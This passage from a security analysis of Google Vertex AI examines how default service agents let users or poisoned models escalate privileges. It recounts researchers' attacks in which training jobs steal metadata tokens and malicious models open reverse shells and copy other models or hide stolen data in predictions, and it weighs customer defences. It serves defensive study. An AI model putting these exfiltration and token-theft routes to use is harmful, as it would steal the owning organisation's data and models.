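In the custom-job finding, Vertex AI is the confused deputy. It runs code as the Custom Code Service Agent for anyone allowed to start a custom job. IAM checks that Mira, the junior data scientist in the bank example, may start a job and that the agent may read the payroll bucket, but neither check establishes whether Mira may use the agent's authority. As at Tymshare, the feature became dangerous because of what its operator let it access.

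The attacker gains much more here than at Tymshare. The user there could choose which file the compiler wrote debugging text into, but could not make the compiler do anything its programmers had not written. Mira writes the program herself, so she can perform any operation that the agent's token allows.

Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file. That repair depends on an honest compiler, so it wouldn't work for Vertex AI, where a malicious training job would always choose the stronger authority. Vertex AI has to decide which identity a job gets, and what that identity can do, before the customer's code starts.

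Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could give it one for the billing file only if the user already had it. In the bank example, Mira would attach capabilities for the card payments and the experiments bucket to her job, and the job could open nothing else. Like a capability, an access token can be used by whoever holds it. But it identifies no particular file or bucket, so its holder can do everything the agent may do within the token's scopes.

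A poisoned model is closer to a Trojan horse, which Hardy called the companion problem. The engineer who deploys it is allowed to deploy models and does not intend to steal any, but is running a program the attacker wrote. A better check on the engineer's permissions would therefore not stop the attack.

Shparaga and Hasson use a simple test for a confused deputy: an action yields privileges that the action itself does not require. If *R* stands for the permissions needed to start a job, the excess is:

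*excess = (A ∩ S) \ R*

Everyone who can start a job already holds *R*, so nobody can gain more than the excess. The excess measures the design rather than what any one person gets out of it. In the bank example, the excess is 13 permissions, and Mira gains 7 of them.

### A default identity that nobody needs permission to use

According to Google Cloud, users of most services need the `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` permission on a service account before they can attach it to a resource, such as a job or a machine, and run code under that account. Administrators can grant this permission separately for each account.

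Customers run into the `actAs` check when they use their own service accounts with Vertex AI. In *Service account error in Vertex AI pipeline while uploading the fine-tuned model*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user tuning Llama 2 had created an account with the two roles that the instructions specified. The tuning succeeded, but the upload failed because the user didn't have permission to act as the account. In another thread, *PipelineJob using a dedicated service account*, someone tested pipeline jobs and concluded that whoever starts one under a dedicated account needs `actAs`.

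The Custom Code Service Agent has no equivalent check. Unit 42 needed only the permission to create custom jobs to use it. Suppose the bank creates an account that can read only the card payments. Mira needs an extra permission to use that account, but she can use the agent, which can also read the payroll files, by leaving the account field blank.

Google probably could not extend the existing check to the agent without some redesign. The agent's email address indicates that it belongs to one of Google's projects, where a customer's administrator cannot grant `actAs`. Google would need a new permission, or a setting that makes customers name an account for every job.

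Google has closed a similar gap before. Several of its services once let users attach service accounts they had no permission to use, which Google Cloud said could let them "gain elevated, non-obvious permissions".

| Service | What users could once do without `actAs` |
|---|---|
| App Engine, which hosts web applications | Deploy an application that ran as the service's default account |
| Managed Airflow, which schedules workflows | Attach any service account in the project |
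| Dataflow, Cloud Data Fusion and Managed Service for Apache Spark, which process data | Attach the default account for virtual machines |
| Dataform, which manages BigQuery workflows | Run a workflow as an account they could not otherwise use |

Google now requires the check in all of these services. Vertex AI isn't on the list, perhaps because the list covers accounts in the customer's project and Vertex AI uses a service agent by default.

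The change took a long time. According to *GCP .actAs d-day > How not to remediate* (2021), Google told affected customers in July 2020 that certain data-science products would stop skipping the check on 27 January 2021. But the old behaviour still exists in the organisations where the missing check gives some users extra access, because those users can deploy the resources but lack permission to act as the account. Google has told these organisations how to turn the check on once they have granted the missing permission to everyone who needs it.

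Granting the permission to all current users doesn't change their access, but it lets an administrator see who may use the account and withdraw the permission from anyone who shouldn't have it.

### Roles that cover the whole project

The missing check lets Mira use the agent. She can reach the payroll files because Google grants the agent's role over the whole project. If the role covered only the buckets a job needed, a stolen token would give her access only to those buckets, and the list of other buckets would be of little use to her.

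Google can't know in advance which buckets a customer's training code will read. A default identity therefore has to cover the whole project, or else some first jobs will fail until an administrator grants access. Google chose the broad role for custom jobs, but it has chosen differently for other parts of Vertex AI. Google Cloud lists several service agents with much less access:

- The agent for managed notebooks can write logs and handle monitoring data. Its role includes no access to stored files or BigQuery.
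- The agent for Agent Sandbox, an isolated environment for AI agents, can read, create and delete stored files and download container images. It has no BigQuery access and cannot obtain tokens for other accounts.
- The agent that runs custom code in extensions, which connect models to other software, also has no BigQuery access. However, it can change who may open individual files, which the Custom Code Service Agent cannot do.

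Google describes the first two roles as having "restricted permissions", so it recognises the value of limiting such accounts. But even the Sandbox role grants access to every file in the project, so the payroll files would be as exposed to it as to the Custom Code Service Agent.

Besides its warning about custom jobs, Google states that permission to create an AI agent on Agent Engine implies read access to the project's stored files. This second warning doesn't mention the permission to update an existing agent, which XM Cyber's attack used, so an administrator who followed the warning literally could still leave the project exposed to that attack.

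### One identity for many deployments

The decisive choice in the deployed-model finding was to run separate deployments under one account that could read every deployment's images and files.

With *n* models under one account that can read everything, there are *n* × (*n* − 1) ways for one model to copy another. The bank has four models, so there are 12 ways. A fifth model would raise that to 20, because it could copy the other four and they could copy it. If each deployment had its own account, limited to its own files, the number would be zero no matter how many models the bank deployed.

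Google already had much of the information it needed to separate deployments from one another. The repository addresses published by Unit 42 include a deployment ID, so Vertex AI was already tracking which image belonged to which deployment. Google would still have had to create an account for each deployment and delete it afterwards, which is a substantial job across every customer. It may have considered this unnecessary because all the models in a tenant project belong to the same customer.

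That reasoning holds only if everyone who can deploy a model for the customer is allowed to see all the customer's other models, and if every model is trustworthy. The first condition may not hold at a bank whose fraud and lending teams share a project, nor the second at a company that deploys models from public sites.

The Custom Code Service Agent is also shared by all the custom jobs in a project, which is why every later job could access the insurance subsidiary's files in the earlier example.

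### Read access and the harm of copying

Google gave the serving account only read access, so the researchers could not change or delete other models. Unit 42 wrote that such access "can yield significant power with just a bit of imagination".

Google hasn't explained its choice, but read-only access is a common precaution against sabotage and accidents. It suits a system whose owner mainly fears losing data or service. A trained model also needs protection against copying. The bank can restore its fraud model from a backup if an attacker deletes it, but it can't get back a copy the attacker has taken, and may never find out that the copy exists.

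Google's documentation also treats read access as the modest option. It says in general terms that service agents have read-only access to a project's data, as does an older Japanese edition, Google Cloud's *IAM を使用した Vertex AI のアクセス制御*. Even if this were true of every agent, each could still copy all the customer's files.

Read requests can also provide access, not just information. A program gets a token from the metadata server with an ordinary read request. In the deployed-model finding, the "get" permission on clusters let the researchers connect to them. In the Ray finding, the "get" and "list" permissions on clusters gave access to a root shell. An administrator who judges permissions by these verbs would rate them all as low risk.

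### How Amazon and Microsoft assign identities

SageMaker, Amazon's counterpart to Vertex AI, requires anyone who starts a training job to specify an execution role, an identity in the customer's own account. That person also needs the `iam:PassRole` permission for that role, so the bank could let Mira use a role that reads card payments but not one that reads payroll files.

This doesn't protect a customer who sets it up carelessly. If the bank lets Mira pass any role, or creates a single broad role for the whole team, she can take that role's credentials from inside the container much as she would take the agent's token. But the bank has to make that mistake first, whereas in Vertex AI the broad access is there from the first job.

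Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning can run a job under a managed identity, the equivalent of a service account, attached to a cluster of machines. Anyone allowed to run jobs on that cluster can use the identity, so this option has the same weakness as a shared service agent. Azure can also let a job read data under the identity of the user who submitted the job. With that option, Mira's job could read only what she can read herself.

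| Arrangement | Who chooses the identity | What the launcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI, default | Google | Permission to start the job |
| Vertex AI, customer's own account | The launcher | `actAs` on the account as well |
| SageMaker | The launcher | `iam:PassRole` on the role as well |
| Azure, cluster's managed identity | Whoever set up the cluster | Permission to run jobs on the cluster |
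| Azure, user's identity | The job takes the launcher's own | The launcher's own access to the data |

The last arrangement removes the escalation but ties the job to a person. Google uses separate resource identities because jobs and endpoints may keep running after the employee who started them leaves. That concern applies here too, more strongly to an endpoint that runs for years than to a training job that ends the same afternoon.

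### The dispute over defaults

Google has reasonable arguments for its design. A training service needs to read training data, and new customers want their first job to work without having to configure access control. Google documents which account each container uses and explains when to replace it, such as when a customer wants to give jobs "fewer permissions". On this view, a customer who keeps the default and lets many people start jobs has accepted the consequences.

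That argument was weaker in 2024 because Google had not yet added its explicit warning about custom jobs. After Google revised its documentation in 2026, Unit 42 also replied that the security implications of documented behaviour may not be obvious. A customer can read that jobs run as the Custom Code Service Agent without realising that starting a job lets an employee read the payroll files.

Shparaga and Hasson responded to Google's "working as intended" by pointing out that the configuration remains the default, so customers have to protect themselves. Their argument is strongest if most customers keep the defaults, which is plausible, but neither XM Cyber nor Unit 42 gives a figure. XM Cyber says that 98% of enterprises are experimenting with AI or deploying infrastructure for it, but this doesn't show how they configure their accounts.

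The two forum threads offer some indirect evidence, since users in both tried the safer approach and ran into errors. Several people in *PipelineJob using a dedicated service account* reported the same difficulty. Another participant explained that one user's solution worked because the identity involved held the Editor role, which is far broader than the single permission it needed. A few posts can't establish how common this is, but they show how a customer might go back to the default or fix the error by granting too much access.

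Substitution also has limits that Google acknowledges. For batch inference, which processes many records at once, Google Cloud still uses the service agent to reach Cloud Storage and BigQuery even when the customer has configured another account. Customers can't use their own account to download container images. Each project can have at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service, so a bank with 50 training jobs that each need different permissions would have to share accounts between jobs or split them across projects or regions.

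Replacing the default identity with a customer's own account helps only if someone keeps the new account's permissions narrow, because these accounts can become over-privileged too. IT Brief Australia quoted Kishor Patil, an engineering manager at the retailer Best Buy, who recalled abandoned service accounts, unclear ownership and "permissions that kept growing over time". Patil was endorsing a Google product meant to solve this problem, but the problem is familiar.

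### What platform changes would achieve

The bank example shows how much each possible change would help. Mira currently gains 7 permissions through a custom job. The last column concerns a poisoned model that tries to copy the bank's other models.

| Change | Mira's gain | Effect on a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's role to stored files | 5 | None, because the model runs under a different account |
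| Limit tokens to Cloud Storage | 5 | It could still copy model files |
| Give each job or deployment its own identity, with only the access it needs | 0 | It could read only its own files |
| Check at launch whether the user may use the agent | 0 if the bank refuses permission, 7 if it grants it | None, because the engineer is allowed to deploy models |

Separate identities are the only change in the table that deals with both findings. They are also the most work.

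**Narrower default roles.** Google could narrow the custom-job role, but jobs would fail for any customer whose training code uses the removed access. Hardy described the same problem at Tymshare, where each new restriction on opening files broke legitimate programs. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Google may be able to remove some permissions from the agent's role without disrupting customers' training code. For example, the role lets the agent obtain tokens for other service accounts, but XM Cyber found that the scopes of a Ray cluster's token blocked this. If custom jobs receive tokens with the same scopes, no training code can depend on that permission through its default token. Removing the permission would then carry little risk, unless one of Google's own systems uses the agent in some other way.

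A scope applies to a whole service. It can stop a training job from accessing Gmail or IAM, but the scopes XM Cyber reported do not separate card payments from payroll files within a service. Scopes are therefore useful as a second limit, but they are a poor substitute for a narrow role. Letting customers edit the broad scopes on an AI agent's token would modestly help those who know which services their code uses.

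**A check at launch** would give administrators a clear way to decide who may use the powerful default identity. They would have to grant one more permission to each data scientist who needs that identity, and some would probably grant it to everybody. The App Engine and Airflow cases suggest that Google could introduce such a check for new customers first and move existing customers over gradually. Google has announced no such plan for the Custom Code Service Agent.

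Google has gone furthest in giving each workload its own identity, though only for AI agents. By default, an agent's identity can use models and access the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. According to Google Cloud, an administrator must then grant it the necessary roles on each resource it should use.

That is the main drawback. To reduce it, Google Cloud recommends granting common permissions, such as logging, to all the AI agents in a project at once, and granting access to data individually. A hurried administrator could use the same group grant for the data, which would give every agent the same data access, as a shared account does.

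The new identities also improve the record of who did what. If the customer has turned on logging, the logs record both identities when an AI agent acts on a user's behalf. A log of a custom job's access to the payroll files would show only the shared service agent's address.

An AI agent's tokens normally work only inside the environment that Google issued them for. The agent's creator can turn this protection off, although Google strongly discourages it. The protection is therefore weaker against a dishonest developer than against an outsider who steals a token.

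Customers have to choose these identities when they create an AI agent. Otherwise, the agent still uses a service agent or a service account. Google's instructions describe the identities for AI agents on Agent Runtime, but not for custom jobs or serving containers, the two components in the 2024 findings.

On 11 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced a limited preview that gives verifiable identities to AI agents running on other companies' clouds. None of the entries from 6 to 23 November lists a change to the default identity of a custom job.

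## How customers can limit what jobs and models reach

In both 2024 attacks, the researchers ran their own code, obtained a token and used it to copy data or models. Customers have little control over token requests, because legitimate code makes them too, but they have more control over what code runs and what a token can be used for.

### Replacing the default account

Customers can create a custom service account and give it only the roles a job or model needs. An attacker could still run code or take the account's token, but the token would only allow what those roles permit.

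To use a particular service account for training, the customer enters its email address when starting the job. For a deployed model, the customer chooses the account from a drop-down list in the deployment settings. A developer can also name an account when deploying an AI agent, which Google recommended after Unit 42 reported its 2026 findings. The agent's token may still have very broad scopes, so the customer has to limit access through the account's roles.

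If Mira's job runs under an account that can only read the card payments, she gains no permissions instead of 7. She also needs permission to act as that account, according to *custom job.proto*, Rust Digger's copy of Google's definition of a custom job.

For deployed models, the account that matters is the one the malicious model runs under, so the bank would have to specify an account with limited permissions for every model it deploys, including those it has no reason to suspect. Doing this only for its most valuable model would not protect that model, because its files would still be in the tenant project, where another model running under the default account may be able to read them. Unit 42 does not report testing a deployment with a specified account.

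Custom accounts don't replace the defaults everywhere. Vertex AI's default account still downloads container images, so it keeps its access to them. The service agent still handles the data for batch inference, so it still matters who can start batch jobs, even if the model has an account with narrow permissions. Google Cloud allows at most 20 accounts per project, region and service, so a large team may do better with one account for each sensitive dataset than with one for each job.

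Predictions need an additional grant. The customer must give the Service Account Admin role on the custom account to the Agent Platform Service Agent, the platform's general service agent. (This is a different account from the Custom Code Service Agent.)

The role lets its holder change who may use the account. An attacker who controlled the Agent Platform Service Agent could add their own account to the list of permitted users and keep access after the stolen token expired. The published attacks on Vertex AI took tokens for other accounts, so this risk is still theoretical.

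Under Google's instructions, an administrator makes the grant only on the custom account. Making it on the whole project instead would give the agent control over every service account there, including any that can administer the project. Giving the custom account few roles also limits the damage if someone misuses the grant.

Customers can keep custom service accounts in a different project from their jobs. The Custom Code Service Agent's role lets it obtain tokens for every service account in its own project, so if some jobs still run under that agent, the role doesn't cover accounts kept elsewhere. The customer then has to let the Agent Platform Service Agent create tokens for each of those accounts, which moves some of the trust to another Google-managed account.

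### Making a named account compulsory

An attacker can avoid a narrow account by leaving the account field blank. The customer therefore needs a way to refuse such jobs.

An organisation policy can probably control which service accounts custom jobs use. The policy is a set of rules that Google Cloud checks when someone creates a resource, and it can apply to one project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Create custom organization policy constraints* lists the service account among the custom job fields that a rule can test. The bank could write a rule that rejects any job with no named account, or with an account that isn't on an approved list.

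Google's example for custom jobs restricts the machine type, not the account. But Google Cloud's *建立自訂機構政策限制*, the equivalent guide for endpoints, shows a rule that rejects an endpoint if its encryption-key field is empty, and a rule for an empty account field should work the same way. Google Cloud's *Services that support custom constraints* lists rules on custom jobs as generally available. The bank could use Google's dry-run mode to find legitimate jobs that the rule would break.

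Such a rule would have stopped the job in Unit 42's test from starting under the service agent. It has several gaps, though.

The guide covers custom jobs, hyperparameter tuning jobs (which repeat training with different settings) and jobs that search for a good network design. It does not list training pipelines, another type of resource whose code runs as the Custom Code Service Agent by default. If a training pipeline creates a custom job internally, the rule may still apply. A customer can test this by starting a training pipeline with the account field blank.

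Vertex AI Pipelines has its own rules. According to Google Cloud's *Use custom constraints with pipelines*, a rule can check which account a pipeline run uses, but Google does not enforce it on runs scheduled through the scheduler interface. A user whose run is rejected might therefore succeed by scheduling the same run for a few minutes later.

Rules also don't affect resources that already exist. If the bank introduced one today, a job that Mira started yesterday would keep running under the service agent.

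The largest gap is that Google Cloud's list of endpoint fields does not include the account that a deployed model runs under. The list does include the account for a deployment resource pool, a set of machines that several models can share. An organisation can therefore require a named account for a pool, but apparently not for an ordinary deployment. Someone who deploys a malicious model can still choose the default account.

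Customers can also control which account workloads use on a persistent resource, Vertex AI's term for a cluster that keeps running between jobs. A Ray cluster is one kind. According to Google Cloud, the `enable_custom_service_account` setting makes every workload on the cluster run under a customer's account. With the setting off, workloads use the Custom Code Service Agent.

For a Ray cluster, the customer must also name the account when creating the cluster, and users need permission to act as that account. If the cluster only receives jobs, the customer can instead leave its account blank and name one in each job.

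With this setting on, the token that XM Cyber's read-only user found on the head node would presumably have belonged to the account the customer chose. The user would still have had a shell, but the setting could have kept them away from most of the project's data. Whoever creates the cluster has to turn the setting on, and the guide to organisation policies for training does not list persistent resources among the types it covers.

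### Permissions that let people run code

Permission to create custom jobs and permission to deploy models both let someone run code inside Vertex AI. Before granting either, an administrator should consider whether the person needs to train or publish models and whether they should be allowed to run any code under the account that the job or model will use.

Google Cloud's predefined roles include several permissions of this kind. The table gives examples of the roles, not a complete list.

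| Permission | What its holder can run | Predefined roles that include it |
|---|---|---|
| `aiplatform.customJobs.create` | Training code | Vertex AI Administrator, Editor |
| `aiplatform.endpoints.deploy` | A model's files and serving image | Vertex AI Administrator |
| `aiplatform.pipelineJobs.create` | The steps of a pipeline | Vertex AI Administrator, Colab Enterprise User, Notebook Executor User |
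| `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` | An AI agent and its tools | Vertex AI Administrator, Express Admin |

The role that gives an analyst access to Colab Enterprise, Google's hosted notebook service, covers pipelines too, which an administrator might not expect. It also includes permission to create schedules, so its holders may also be able to use the scheduling gap in organisation policies.

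Unit 42 recommends that "only a very few individuals" be able to deploy models without strict oversight in a project that holds sensitive models. The bank could create a custom role for Mira that lets her examine models and query endpoints but not start jobs or deploy anything. A colleague or an automated release system would then run approved jobs and deployments for her.

This would stop an insider, or a thief with an insider's login, at the start of either attack. It gives much less protection against a poisoned public model, because the person who deploys the model has permission to do so. An automated release system also becomes a target, since anyone who can change what it deploys doesn't need that permission themselves.

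Removing a person's deployment permission may not stop them from deploying models if they can still run code under a Google-managed account. The default account for AI agents, for example, can deploy models to endpoints, and Unit 42 found that its token had broad scopes. Someone who could update an AI agent might use that token to deploy a model already in the registry, though none of the researchers reports trying this. The account's role does not include permission to import a new model.

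### Separate projects

Unit 42 also recommends keeping development and test environments separate from production. In Google Cloud, this works best when each environment has its own project.

Separating development and production projects should help because Vertex AI dedicates each tenant project to one customer project. If the bank tests a poisoned model in a development project, the serving container runs in that project's tenant project, which holds the images and files for the development models. The production models are in another tenant project, where the stolen token should have no permissions. Unit 42 did not test this boundary, but the attack it describes depends on access within a single tenant project.

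Keeping development and production in separate projects also limits what a malicious job can reach, because the Custom Code Service Agent's standard role covers only one project. A job in the development project could read all the development data, but not the production data.

Both protections disappear if the customer reconnects the projects. For example, an administrator might give the development agent access to a production bucket, or copy the records into development, because a data scientist wants realistic data.

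To move a model from development to production, the bank can have Vertex AI copy it between projects using a custom service account. The account must belong to the destination project, and the person making the copy needs permission to act as the account. The bank can therefore let a production account read a finished development model without giving any development account access to production.

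However, copying a model also copies its code. If nobody examines the model first, the bank has only delayed the attack until the model reaches production. A single production project also keeps all the production models together, so the bank might want a separate project for an especially valuable model.

### Checking models and images

Unit 42 advises customers to validate every model before deployment, whether from a public site or a colleague. The check needs to cover both the container image and the model file, because the malicious code was in the image in 2024 and in a pickle file in Hadad's 2026 test.

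The simplest precaution with container images is to allow only those that the customer has built or reviewed. An approval should refer to the image's digest, because someone can later move a tag such as "latest" to a different image. Organisation policies can restrict which images custom jobs use. Policies for endpoints cannot check the image, but they can check the deployed model, so a policy might be able to allow only approved models from the registry. A customer would have to test whether Google applies such a policy when someone adds a model to an existing endpoint.

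Customers can scan pickled model files for instructions that start programs or open network connections. A format that stores only weights is safer. Neither precaution shows what an unfamiliar container image will do.

The bank could also run a new model in an empty project and watch what it tries to contact. A model that immediately opened a reverse shell, as Unit 42's did, would be fairly easy to catch there. One that waited a week, or looked for other models before doing anything, might go undetected.

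Organisations can set a policy that controls which models people may use from Model Garden, Google's catalogue of ready-made models. Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models* says this policy does not apply to models in the customer's own registry, so it would not stop an engineer from importing a poisoned model downloaded elsewhere.

An approved name can also belong to a malicious model. In the research on abandoned Hugging Face accounts, the malicious model had the same name as the original. A policy that identified models only by name would have allowed the replacement. Customers can avoid this problem by keeping a reviewed copy of the model and deploying that copy.

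### Limiting outgoing connections

VPC Service Controls mainly addresses the last step of an attack, when data leaves. The customer sets a perimeter around chosen projects and services, and Google restricts traffic across it. Google Cloud says training data and the customer's own models cannot leave the perimeter.

The Google-managed environment that runs a customer's training code normally has direct access to the internet. If the customer sets up a perimeter, Google blocks that access, and the customer has to route any necessary traffic through a proxy server in its own network. The reverse shells in Unit 42's tests needed an outgoing connection, so they would probably have failed unless the proxy allowed that connection.

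The steps for blocking internet access depend on how the customer connects its network to Vertex AI. With the older private services access, Google's network keeps its route to the internet until the customer also turns on VPC Service Controls for that connection. Google describes the block as applying to custom training, pipelines, private endpoints and AI agents, so a customer with a public endpoint should check that its containers cannot reach the internet.

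A perimeter can also make a stolen token less useful outside it. If the bank's perimeter includes Cloud Storage and BigQuery, requests for the bank's data from a thief's own computer should fail even with a valid token. If it includes only Vertex AI, the thief may still be able to read the buckets. Google recommends including every service that supports perimeters.

If a customer creates an endpoint before adding its project to a perimeter, later attempts to deploy a model to the endpoint fail. An AI agent deployed before the project is added causes no such error, but it keeps its access to the public internet, so the customer has to redeploy it to protect it.

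A perimeter does not restrict what code can read inside it. Mira's job could copy the payroll files into the experiments bucket, which she is allowed to open. A malicious model could hide pieces of a stolen adapter in its predictions and return them to anyone allowed to query the endpoint. Perimeters can also have flaws, as with the Vertex AI bug Google announced in December 2024.

Inside a perimeter, pipelines cannot download packages from the public Python repository while they run, so developers have to build the packages into an image beforehand or keep them in a private repository. This is inconvenient, but it gives the customer a fixed set of software to review. Google's logging of prediction requests and responses also stops working, which removes one way of noticing strange predictions.

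### What customers can see in their logs

Google Cloud's audit logs record who did what to a project's resources. They don't stop an attack, and they are much more useful for the custom-job attack than for the deployed-model attack.

| Action | Where it happens | What the customer's logs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone starts a job or deploys a model | Customer project | The person's account |
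| The code requests a token from the metadata server | The machine running the container | Nothing |
| A job's token reads a bucket or table | Customer project | The service agent's address |
| A model's token lists clusters and downloads images | Tenant project | Nothing |
| A model's token copies files and adapters | Tenant project | Nothing |

Even the third row depends on the customer's settings, because Google Cloud logs access to BigQuery data by default but logs access to Cloud Storage data only if the customer turns this on. Busy buckets can produce many log entries, so some customers may prefer to turn on logging only for sensitive buckets.

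An investigator can try to link the service agent's address to a person by comparing the times of the reads with the times of the jobs, but this is difficult when many jobs run at once. If each team has its own custom account, the address at least identifies the team. A request from an unfamiliar network address would be a stronger sign that someone had copied the token out of the job.

If someone imported a malicious model from an unknown source and deployed it, the bank might see those two steps and nothing else unusual. In Hadad's test, the attacker's token gave access to the tenant project's logs, so the attacker may have been able to see more of that project than the customer could.

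### Two teams and one sensitive model

Suppose the bank's fraud team and letters team share a project that holds a bucket of card payments, a bucket of customers' letters, the fraud model, and a language model the letters team tuned to write replies. The tuned model's adapter is the most sensitive item because a thief could use it with the open-weight model it modifies.

Mira works on the fraud team. She can read the payments but not the letters, and she can start jobs and deploy models. She might start a malicious job herself, or her team might unknowingly deploy a malicious model from a public site. The table applies if the default accounts have the same access as in Unit 42's tests and the adapter is only in the tenant project. Each row shows the effect of one change to the original setup.

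| Change | Malicious job | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reads, changes and deletes payments and letters | Copies the fraud model and the adapter |
| Create a payments-only account for jobs, but leave it optional | No change, because Mira can leave the field blank | No change |
| Require that account for every job | Reads payments only | No change |
| Name a custom account for the letters model | No change | No change |
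| Name a custom account for the malicious model | No change | Reads its own files and whatever else the account may read |
| Let only two senior colleagues start jobs and deploy models | Mira cannot start it | No change if a senior colleague deploys it |
| Give the letters team its own project | Reads, changes and deletes payments only | Copies the fraud model only |
| Add a perimeter that blocks the internet | Still reads the letters, and can copy them to a bucket Mira can open | Still reads the adapter, but cannot send it to an outside server |
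| Turn on logs for stored files | No change in access, but the bank can see the reads | No change in access, and the bank cannot see the copying |

Moving the letters team to a separate project protects the adapter best. It works even if the fraud team forgets to specify a service account or doesn't notice that a public model is malicious. The bank has to manage another project, but the fraud team can still use the letters model. The letters team can allow the fraud team's software to query that one endpoint, but not to change it or deploy anything beside it.

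After the move, the bank should still require a payments-only account for the fraud team's jobs. Otherwise, Mira could change or delete payment records she is only supposed to read. A perimeter around both projects would make it harder for an outsider to receive anything a malicious job or model copied.

The letters team also has to be careful about what it deploys next to its adapter. If it tests a public model in the new project, that model will run in the same tenant project as the adapter, which would recreate the original problem. Testing such models in a third project that contains nothing worth stealing would be safer.
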